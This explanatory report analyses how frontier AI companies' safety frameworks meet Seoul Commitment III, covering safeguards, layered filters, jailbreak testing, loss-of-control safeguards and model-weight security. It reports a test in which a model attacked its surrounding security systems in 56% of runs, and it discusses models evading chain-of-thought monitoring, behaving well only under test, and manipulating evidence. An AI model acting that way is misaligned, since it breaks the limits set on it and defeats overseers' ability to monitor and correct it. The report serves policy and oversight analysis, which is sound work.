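# The third Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitment: stating how mitigations will keep risks within thresholds

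## What does the third Seoul commitment ask companies to state?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary pledges by AI companies about severe risks from their most capable models. Companies most often plan for three risks: help with building biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledges at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The sixteen initial signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government added names to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax bring the total to twenty, the figure in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*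 (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Every signatory promised to publish a framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and manages severe risks. Companies use different names for it, such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) and Preparedness Framework (OpenAI). *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the deadline as the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

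Under Commitment III, each company must "articulate", for its own models, "how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented to keep risks within defined thresholds". A mitigation is anything that lowers a risk. The full text is in AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies.

A company has to explain how it gets from a risk to a choice of mitigation, usually by describing the steps by which someone could do harm with the model and finding the ones a measure could block. It also has to state how it implements its measures, including which models get them, who is responsible, and by when they must work: during training, before release, or before the company's own staff use the model widely. The commitment also requires the measures to be sufficient to keep risks within thresholds, since a company can choose measures carefully and install them on time but still leave too much risk.

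The text gives two examples of mitigations. "Modifying system behaviours" covers safeguards such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. "Robust security controls for unreleased model weights" covers protecting the learned numbers that make up a model. The safeguards depend on the security, because someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own machines and train the refusals away. The second example is limited to unreleased weights, since theft is no longer a concern once a company has made the weights available for download. Users can then also run the model without the company's filters.

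The preamble also addresses weight security, listing investment in cybersecurity and insider-threat protection among the current good practices that signatories promise to follow. Commitment III ties this protection to thresholds, so it has to be enough for the risk a particular model poses.

### What Commitment III takes from its neighbours

Commitment II asks each signatory to set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are to reaching them. A company that hasn't set thresholds can't state how its mitigations will keep risk within them.

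Commitment IV covers what signatories will do if risks are not kept within the thresholds. They agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge that the residual risk, the risk left after mitigations, stays below the thresholds. In the extreme case, they agree not to develop or deploy the model at all. Under Commitment V, they agree to keep checking that mitigations are adequate and to add more where needed. This matters because people keep finding ways around safeguards after release.

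Commitment VII lets companies withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies should still share more with trusted actors such as their home governments. The exception is reasonable for weight security, since a full account of the defences would help a thief. But when a published framework contains little detail on security, someone who has only that document can't tell whether the plan is thin or the company has withheld the details of a good one.

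### Thresholds and the risk that remains

A note to the commitments lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment setting or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. Most companies have defined theirs by capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe abilities beyond which a system poses too much risk, from risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much.

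A developer can test a model's capabilities by setting it tasks and counting how many it completes. The probability of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, attributes this to the lack of historical data and the possibility of unprecedented failures.

The drawback of this choice is that a capability threshold marks only the point where a model would be too dangerous *without* mitigations, not how much danger the company will accept *with* them. For example, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, current when METR made its survey, has a fairly concrete "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model crosses it if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with basic relevant training, in creating a known threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards that "sufficiently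 minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. Because "sufficiently" has no agreed measure, two companies could adopt that threshold word for word and tolerate very different odds of disaster. METR notes that there is no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation first and then a second assessment with mitigations in place. The second assessment is either an analysis of residual risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. In either case, the company needs a standard for judging the result.

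Aviation has such a standard, with the US Federal Aviation Administration limiting catastrophic failure conditions to less than one per billion flight hours. At the Paris summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from aviation, the nuclear industry and AI companies to discuss whether frontier AI could have something similar. The OECD's blog post on the meeting, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, lists the obstacles they saw: the systems are new, keep changing, and have so many uses that their risks are hard to estimate. Some participants disagreed, arguing that nuclear power was also new when people in that industry started discussing thresholds.

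### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

Risk management offers a way to connect the danger of a model to the strength of its mitigations. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that a developer start from a risk tolerance, a level of risk it will not exceed, and turn it into pairs of measurable indicators. Each pair has a *key risk indicator*, which is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on certain tasks, and a *key control indicator*, which is a proxy for how well mitigations work. If the risk indicator reaches X, the control indicator must reach Y. If the developer can't reach Y, it pauses development until it can, much as Commitment IV provides.

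Any two of X, Y and the tolerance T determine the third. Let R(k, c) be the yearly risk that remains when a model scores k on the risk indicator and the mitigations score c on the control indicator. R rises with k and falls with c, and the required Y is the smallest c at which R(X, c) ≤ T. A company that publishes X and Y without T has therefore still chosen a T, but Campos and colleagues observe that most outsiders have no way to work out what it is. A model well past X carries more risk at the same Y, so Y has to be strong enough for the most capable model the company would run before its next threshold.

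In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer must protect a model's weights to security level 3 if the model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Level 3 is the middle of five grades defined by the research organisation RAND. This protection is meant to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year.

If a framework listed only its measures, such as encrypted weights, restricted staff access and regular penetration tests, readers could not tell which models would get them or how strong an attacker they should stop, however good the measures were. Adding the 60% trigger and the required level would let an outsider with enough access check whether the company did what it said it would. Adding the 1% would also let people debate whether that should be enough. On a fair reading, Commitment III requires companies to state, for each threshold,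 the standard that mitigations must reach and some reason to believe that the standard suffices. It does not require a number for the tolerated risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' documents, found commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to judge whether its planned response was adequate.

The fictional pair covers only theft. Safeguards need a separate indicator, because a customer can talk the model out of its refusals without stealing anything. Campos and colleagues suggest a score on a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) or the number of jailbroken interactions per month. Once a model passes some level of capability, they would also ask for positive evidence that it will not cause harm. They wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method giving high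 assurance of this for large language models.

The numbers are the weak point. Campos and colleagues would get them by surveying experts. They might ask, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise the odds of a criminal group getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. They concede that such links between capability and risk are still hard to establish. Participants at the Paris discussion also worried that a precise-looking probability can hide the value judgement behind it. For now, it may be more honest to state the pair in words and show the reasoning than to give figures nobody can defend.

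### Who has published a framework

By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the other eight. Six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR also left out IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. One of the eight may have published a framework since.

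Having a framework also does little to show that a company meets Commitment III. METR found safeguards in all twelve documents and weight security in all but Naver's, but capability thresholds in only nine. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described mitigations without capability thresholds, though they could in principle use another kind of threshold, which the commitments allow.

### The same duties in law

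California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It binds "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Section 22757.12(a), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to write, publish and comply with a framework on ten matters. Items 2, 3 and 7 overlap with Commitment III. Item 2 covers thresholds, item 3 covers applying mitigations based on the threshold assessments, and item 7 covers cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Commitment III also uses the word "unreleased".

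The statute has more force than the pledge because a company must follow its own framework, may not make materially false statements about its compliance, and faces civil penalties for violations. It may redact for reasons much like those in Commitment VII, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those reasons permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The statute is weaker on sufficiency. Item 3 covers mitigations that "address the potential for catastrophic risks" but does not mention keeping risk below a threshold. The Act sets the minimum severity of a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It sets no tolerated probability, which leaves that choice to the developer. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks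 in New York and Illinois.

The European Union's counterpart is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and those that don't sign must demonstrate it some other way. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, two of the Code's commitments cover the subject of Seoul Commitment III. Under Commitment 5, signatories implement safety mitigations throughout a model's life so that systemic risks are acceptable, and under Commitment 6 they give their models and physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. Commitment 4 requires them to specify what "acceptable" means and decide on that basis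 whether to proceed, a requirement SB 53 lacks. The public may see less of what they specify, though, because the EU's AI Office gets the full framework, while signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where assessing or mitigating systemic risk requires it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these commitments. The underlying rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission starts enforcing them on 2 August 2026. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index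 Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds.

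## How do the frameworks say safeguards will keep risks within thresholds?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published the most detailed methods for choosing safeguards and deciding whether they are enough. Each company starts by working out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI then sets a target for each safeguard, while Google writes an argument about the risk that remains. Anthropic used to check its safeguards against seven criteria, but replaced those criteria in 2026 with a more general standard.

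### OpenAI's target for each safeguard

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first identify the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They then choose safeguards against each of these ways. For each safeguard, they decide how to measure how well it works and set an "efficacy threshold", the result it has to reach. This threshold plays much the same role as the control indicator that Campos and colleagues propose.

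Suppose the risk is that a novice uses the model to make a known pathogen. The novice might use a jailbreak to get past the model's refusals, so OpenAI could measure how much effort its testers need to do the same. A banned user might also come back under a new name. Identity checks could stop that, and OpenAI could test them by counting how many accounts testers open before anyone notices. OpenAI lists both measures in an appendix, along with the time it takes to patch a new jailbreak, but gives no target for any of them.

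The results go into a Safeguards Report, which also covers the residual risk and the limits of the evidence. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The new framework also requires the company to record why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, though it announced plans to revise the Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

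OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, but doesn't give the efficacy threshold they had to meet. Before releasing the model, OpenAI considered how attackers could use it to cause harm and how it could take unauthorised actions itself. The company combined trained refusals with filters and later detection of abuse to guard against attackers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the threshold, readers can't tell whether 91.5% met the target or fell short and left the other layers to make up the difference.

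### Google's safety case

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has two kinds of threshold. Tracked Capability Levels mark a risk of significant harm, and Critical Capability Levels mark a risk of severe harm. When a model reaches either kind of threshold for misuse, staff build, test and improve a set of safeguards, then assess the residual risk. They must add a safety case only if the model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

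An "appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify, has to accept the residual risk before external release. After release, staff may revise the assessment based on incidents and other monitoring.

In its assessment, Google considers how well the safeguards work, the size of the release, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies' models can already do. If a rival's public model is just as capable and easier to misuse, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

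This makes sense for a single release, since an attacker would probably use the rival's model anyway. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment on stricter terms. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, find that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

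Google judges its safeguards adequate if they reduce the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". It doesn't define "acceptable", so the governance body largely has to decide what level qualifies.

### What remains of Anthropic's seven criteria

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 deployment standard applied to models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. It set seven criteria for showing that Anthropic's safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, which Anthropic was required to do. The table compares these criteria with the plans in version 3.1 of the policy (2026).

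| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show under version 2.2 | Closest match in the plans in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It had mapped the ways someone could misuse the model to cause a catastrophe | Risk Reports explain how threats, capabilities and mitigations fit together |
| Defence in depth | Each layer could catch attempts that got past earlier ones | Filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers |
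| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Red-teaming, with no stated pass mark |
| Rapid remediation | It would find and fix jailbreaks before they added meaningful risk | Advice to the whole industry to detect and act on violations quickly |
| Monitoring | It had specified in advance what evidence would show that risk was acceptable | Bug bounties and threat intelligence |
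| Trusted users | Other controls gave equal assurance where vetted users had fewer safeguards | Access controls for trusted users exempt from the filters |
| Third-party environments | Models on partners' platforms also met the criteria | None listed |

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, so most of the measures remain. However, the plans no longer include a demonstration, for each criterion, that the measures work. Losing the monitoring criterion probably matters most, because a company that chooses its evidence after seeing the results can more easily conclude that the risk is acceptable.

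The new standard is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic addresses this standard to the whole industry and expects to meet it, but won't guarantee that it will, because attackers keep adapting. Anthropic (2026) lists no changes to these protections in the newer version 3.3, of May 2026.

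### Shorter answers from other companies

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI gave shorter answers in their 2025 frameworks, which they may have changed since. Meta aimed to reduce a high-risk model to "moderate" risk before release, meaning roughly that the model would give no significant help towards a catastrophe beyond what existing resources offer. This describes the result Meta wanted but gives little detail on how Meta would check that it had achieved it.

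Microsoft and Amazon planned to test a model again with its safeguards in place. OpenAI used to do this too, but now calls rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, explains that safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, but a determined user will try jailbreaks. A retest is therefore useful only if the testers try hard to break the safeguards.

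xAI set a number. Its August 2025 framework required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. Anyone with access to the model and the queries could check this, which is more than most frameworks offer. But the result depends heavily on the queries, since a model may refuse blunt questions and still answer the same ones in disguise. Whether 1 in 20 is low enough also depends on how much harm a single answer could do.

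### What layered filters have to prove

Companies often argue that no single safeguard has to be very good, because the next one will catch what it misses. Suppose users send 10,000 harmful requests to a model with two filters, each of which misses 5%. The first filter lets 500 through. If the second filter's failures are independent of the first's, it misses 5% of those 500, and 25 requests reach the model. If both filters miss the same requests, all 500 reach the model.

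The number that gets past both is:

10,000 × (first filter's miss rate) × (second filter's miss rate on requests the first one missed)

A company that tests each filter separately never measures the last term. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the two filters' failures raises the expected number to 10,000 × (0.05² + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 73, nearly three times the number expected if the failures were independent.

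Two filters can easily share weaknesses. Developers may train both on the same collection of known jailbreaks, or one way of disguising a request's meaning may work against both. So a company that relies on layered safeguards should test them together and report how many attacks get past all of them, including attacks designed to beat the combination.

Layered safeguards work better if the layers work in different ways. In October 2024 Anthropic planned four layers for its ASL-3 models. First, it would control who gets which version of the model. Second, filters would read requests and answers in real time. Third, slower classifiers would examine answers in more depth, for example by having a model that is cheap to run pass suspicious cases to a stronger one. Fourth, staff would look for jailbreaks and retrain the filters against them. The slower checks can find things the real-time filters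 miss, but the user may already have the answer by then, so these checks reduce harm only if the company acts before the user gets much further.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each attempt has a 0.25% chance of passing both filters, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once, rising to about 63% after 400 attempts. The company therefore needs to show how quickly it notices and blocks people who keep trying. OpenAI's measure of testers' success relative to their resources is useful here. AI Lab Watch is more doubtful about another measure on OpenAI's list, the number of jailbreaks seen in past releases, which gives little reassurance about a skilled team repeatedly attacking a new model.

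A leak rate also doesn't account for who gets the answers. The danger may be small if 25 curious people each get one, but it could be very large if one person gets all 25 and they cover successive steps of making a weapon.

### When the model itself is the threat

Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Safeguards against this are harder to test than safeguards against misuse, because a company can hire people to play the part of a misuser, but here the attacker would be the model, which might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

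OpenAI lists five claims it could make about such a model:

- It lacks the ability to act autonomously.
- It has values that keep it from causing harm.
- It follows instructions that rule out harm.
- Human and AI oversight would catch it.
- Its restricted access would stop it from doing damage.

OpenAI needs one or more of these claims to cover each known path to harm. AI Lab Watch is most worried by the claims about values and instructions, because OpenAI would support them largely with behavioural tests and the record of past models. A model that took catastrophic actions only rarely could pass such tests.

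The claims about oversight and restricted access look easier to check. OpenAI suggests that testers could train an agent to be hostile, or play the hostile agent themselves, and measure how often the monitors catch it. The testers would then know the attacker's intentions, but the result is reassuring only if the stand-in attacker is about as capable as the real model.

In one test, OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better in that situation, but weaker evidence about situations where it might have more to gain or less reason to suspect a test.

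Until April 2026, Google called its misalignment thresholds exploratory. It now uses that label only for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the new misalignment threshold when, without further mitigations, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies required to undermine human control.

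OpenAI still describes its loss-of-control levels as exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself. A model reaches the second of three levels if it can reliably evade detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which both companies rely on, could therefore stop working just as the risk becomes serious, and neither framework specifies what would replace it.

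Anthropic plans to report on its AI systems' capabilities and tendencies and how it monitors them. It expects to have a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. It warns that making this argument will get harder once AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessment, because they might manipulate the evidence.

xAI did set a limit in 2025, a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A model that lied in 40% of cases would pass. It is hard to see how that would keep the risk of losing control within any reasonable threshold.

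### Is OpenAI's standard too vague?

AI Lab Watch considers version 2 of OpenAI's framework better organised than version 1, but objects that its standard for "High" models is too vague to test. The requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk could apply to any dangerous model at any level, and OpenAI doesn't state how confident it has to be. The biology threshold is similarly vague, since it could mean a model that helps 0.01% of novices make a weapon or one that helps all of them.

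OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced this version, promises "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficient safeguards. The requirements are stronger in one respect, because staff must now set a target for each safeguard. But staff choose the targets for each release, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish them. Without the targets, people outside the company can check whether OpenAI wrote a report but not whether the safeguards met them.

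The companies argue that they know too little to be more specific. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which mitigations the model will then need. Google may wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific measures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

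Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, though it thought the delay had improved them. It had also promised a safety margin that its methods could not measure with confidence. It concluded that it needed more flexibility.

These are good reasons not to fix test schedules and methods years in advance, but they don't show that a company must keep its targets private. Before each release, OpenAI could publish how much effort a team of skilled testers must put into seeking dangerous help without getting any, and still be free to change its filters. It could revise that figure for the next model and explain why. A published target might be wrong, or too lenient like xAI's, but outsiders could see the mistake and argue for a better target. Anthropic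 accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

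## How do the frameworks say model weights will be protected, and against whom?

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so the company can learn little from its jailbreak tests about what the thief could do.

A thief also avoids most of the cost of building a model. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model costs far less, an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

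Security has to start earlier than most safeguards, because someone could steal a model before any customer has used it. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR surveyed, a model that reaches the High threshold needs "appropriate security controls" during development, but needs safeguards only before deployment. Google applies its misuse safeguards only to external releases, while its security recommendations also cover internal use and further development. Google does its full capability assessment before a model's first external release, so a model could cross a capability threshold in training some time before staff find out. To reduce this risk, Google sets alert thresholds that a model should trigger before it crosses the capability threshold.

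### Weights that a company publishes

Commitment III does not cover weights that a company has published. Mistral AI, a signatory that has published the weights of many of its models, argues that open weights let users build their own controls. A bank, for example, could run a model on its own machines with filters suited to its business. But because these controls are optional, they won't stop someone who wants to use the model to make a weapon.

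Publication is also permanent. A company can patch a filter or ban an account, but it can't recall files people have already downloaded, even if someone later finds a dangerous use for them.

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic warned that its red-teaming tests might be impossible to pass if it released a model's weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards easily with further training. A company that releases weights therefore has to keep risk within its thresholds mainly by choosing which models to release. The safest rule would be to release only models that would stay within the thresholds without safeguards.

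Google keeps more discretion, since it can accept weaker security for a model past a threshold if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. It must still find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable before release. It would be hard to argue that this risk is acceptable for a dangerous model that anyone could modify, unless equally capable models were already public.

### RAND's five levels

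RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It estimated which attackers could use each method, then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
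| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Software that makes copying weights harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
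| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND says these measures are guidance, not a compliance standard. Strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so excellent encryption won't help if an engineer has left a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere.

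In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that promises SL4 should therefore say whether it promises to stop the attackers SL4 is meant to stop or to install the measures listed for SL4.

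Frontier companies are probably still well short of SL5. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4. This is a personal estimate, and the speaker notes that the information isn't public.

### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, as version 2.2 set it out, aims to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard doesn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new kinds of attack, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic's reason was that further testing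 should confirm that the model wouldn't make these attackers much more dangerous.

To meet the standard, Anthropic had to map the threats, put controls in place, plan audits that included independent testing, and cover any partner that hosts its models. It expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees working on security or closely related tasks. It promised to delete the weights if it could neither meet the standard nor find an equally good interim measure. It also promised to pause training on any model at least as capable until the standard was in place.

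Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before determining whether the model needed it. The company described more than 100 controls. For instance, two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which works because the files are so large. Copying a two-terabyte model would take about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second but about 23 days at one megabyte per second, giving the security team much longer to notice a theft. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary". Some of RAND's experts considered this kind of measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

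That same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now leaves out the people best placed to steal the weights, though it still covers other employees.

Anthropic says in its changelog that the weapons risk it had in mind involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It adds that employees don't change the risk much because few of them could steal the weights. But one employee could be enough, because putting the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic may be right that jailbreaks are more likely, but it couldn't undo a leak the way it can fix a jailbreak. By 2024,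 RAND already knew of at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic still plans to keep its ASL-3 protections and leaves SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. It also plans research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, and reported launching these projects by April 2026.

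### Google's level for each threshold

Google recommends a security level for each of its Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1, of April 2026, recommends "Security Level 2+" for all three kinds of misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation). Earlier versions recommended plain Security Level 2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI. The commentary supports the change because companies increasingly see insiders as a serious threat.

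The "+" stands for extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, teams that look for insider threats, round-the-clock incident response, and tests in which experts imitate a well-resourced attacker. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop much the same attackers. A system at SL3 should *probably stop* them, while Google describes its extra measures only as "designed to address" the risk. Google also follows RAND's goals but leaves itself free to choose the measures.

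Google says it stops short of SL3 on weapons because the people who would gain most from the model's help have few or moderate resources, so they are unlikely to be capable of a major theft. But as with Anthropic's insiders, the thief and the weapon-maker could be different people. For example, a criminal group could steal the weights and sell them.

Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that could help with cyberattacks. It still thinks the harm to innovation from higher security would outweigh the benefit, because automated defences and changes in how society protects itself could limit the damage. That depends on defenders getting the new tools before the thief uses the model.

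Google recommends more security for models that speed up AI research. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Someone who stole a model that can do this could use it to quickly build much more capable ones. But Google says that the field "as a whole" must adopt SL4.

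Google argues that these recommendations do little good unless every developer follows them, since a thief can steal an equally capable model from whichever company has the weakest security. Google can therefore accept a lower level of security if it matches what others apply to similar models. This argument holds when several companies have equally capable models, but not for the first company to cross a threshold, because thieves can't get that capability anywhere else. Strong security at that company alone would give everyone else time to prepare.

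### What the other companies promise

The table compares the triggers and promises in the most detailed frameworks with those in some 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have since changed.

| Company | What triggers protection or sets its level | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Substantial help to people with basic training in making weapons of mass destruction | Protection from most non-state attackers and from untargeted state hacking |
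| Google, version 3.1 | Severe misuse risk | SL2+ |
| Google, version 3.1 | Substantially faster AI progress | SL3 |
| Google, version 3.1 | Full automation of AI research teams | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |
| OpenAI, version 2 | The High threshold | "Appropriate" controls during development |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A risk rating from low to critical | Measures chosen according to the rating |
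| Amazon, 2025 | A Critical Capability Threshold | Measures that include named encryption standards and hardware |
| G42, 2025 | Thresholds for biological threats and hacking | One of four security levels |
| Meta, 2025 | Its risk thresholds | Protection as far as "commercially practicable" |

xAI's 2025 framework describes the attacker as a "motivated non-state actor". This could mean anything from one determined hacker to a large criminal syndicate, but it clearly leaves out states. Naver's framework doesn't cover weight security at all.

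Amazon's approach is the easiest to inspect, because an auditor can confirm that the company uses a particular kind of encryption. But the auditor still wouldn't know who could get in, perhaps by bribing someone who holds the keys. A company that instead names an attacker can hire testers to imitate that attacker and see whether they reach the weights. The best commitment would name the attacker the company must keep out and list its security measures as part of the evidence that it can do so.

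Meta's "commercially practicable" limit is the hardest to reconcile with Commitment III, which requires enough protection to keep risk within the threshold, whatever the cost. If adequate security is too expensive, the company should hold the model back, but this limit could let Meta proceed with the security it can afford.

### What companies disclose

Before Seoul, the White House had obtained similar pledges from AI companies in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke those pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Three of the questions were about weight security:

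- Does the company have cybersecurity practices for model weights?
- Does it have a programme to detect insider threats?
- Does it restrict access to the weights to relevant staff?

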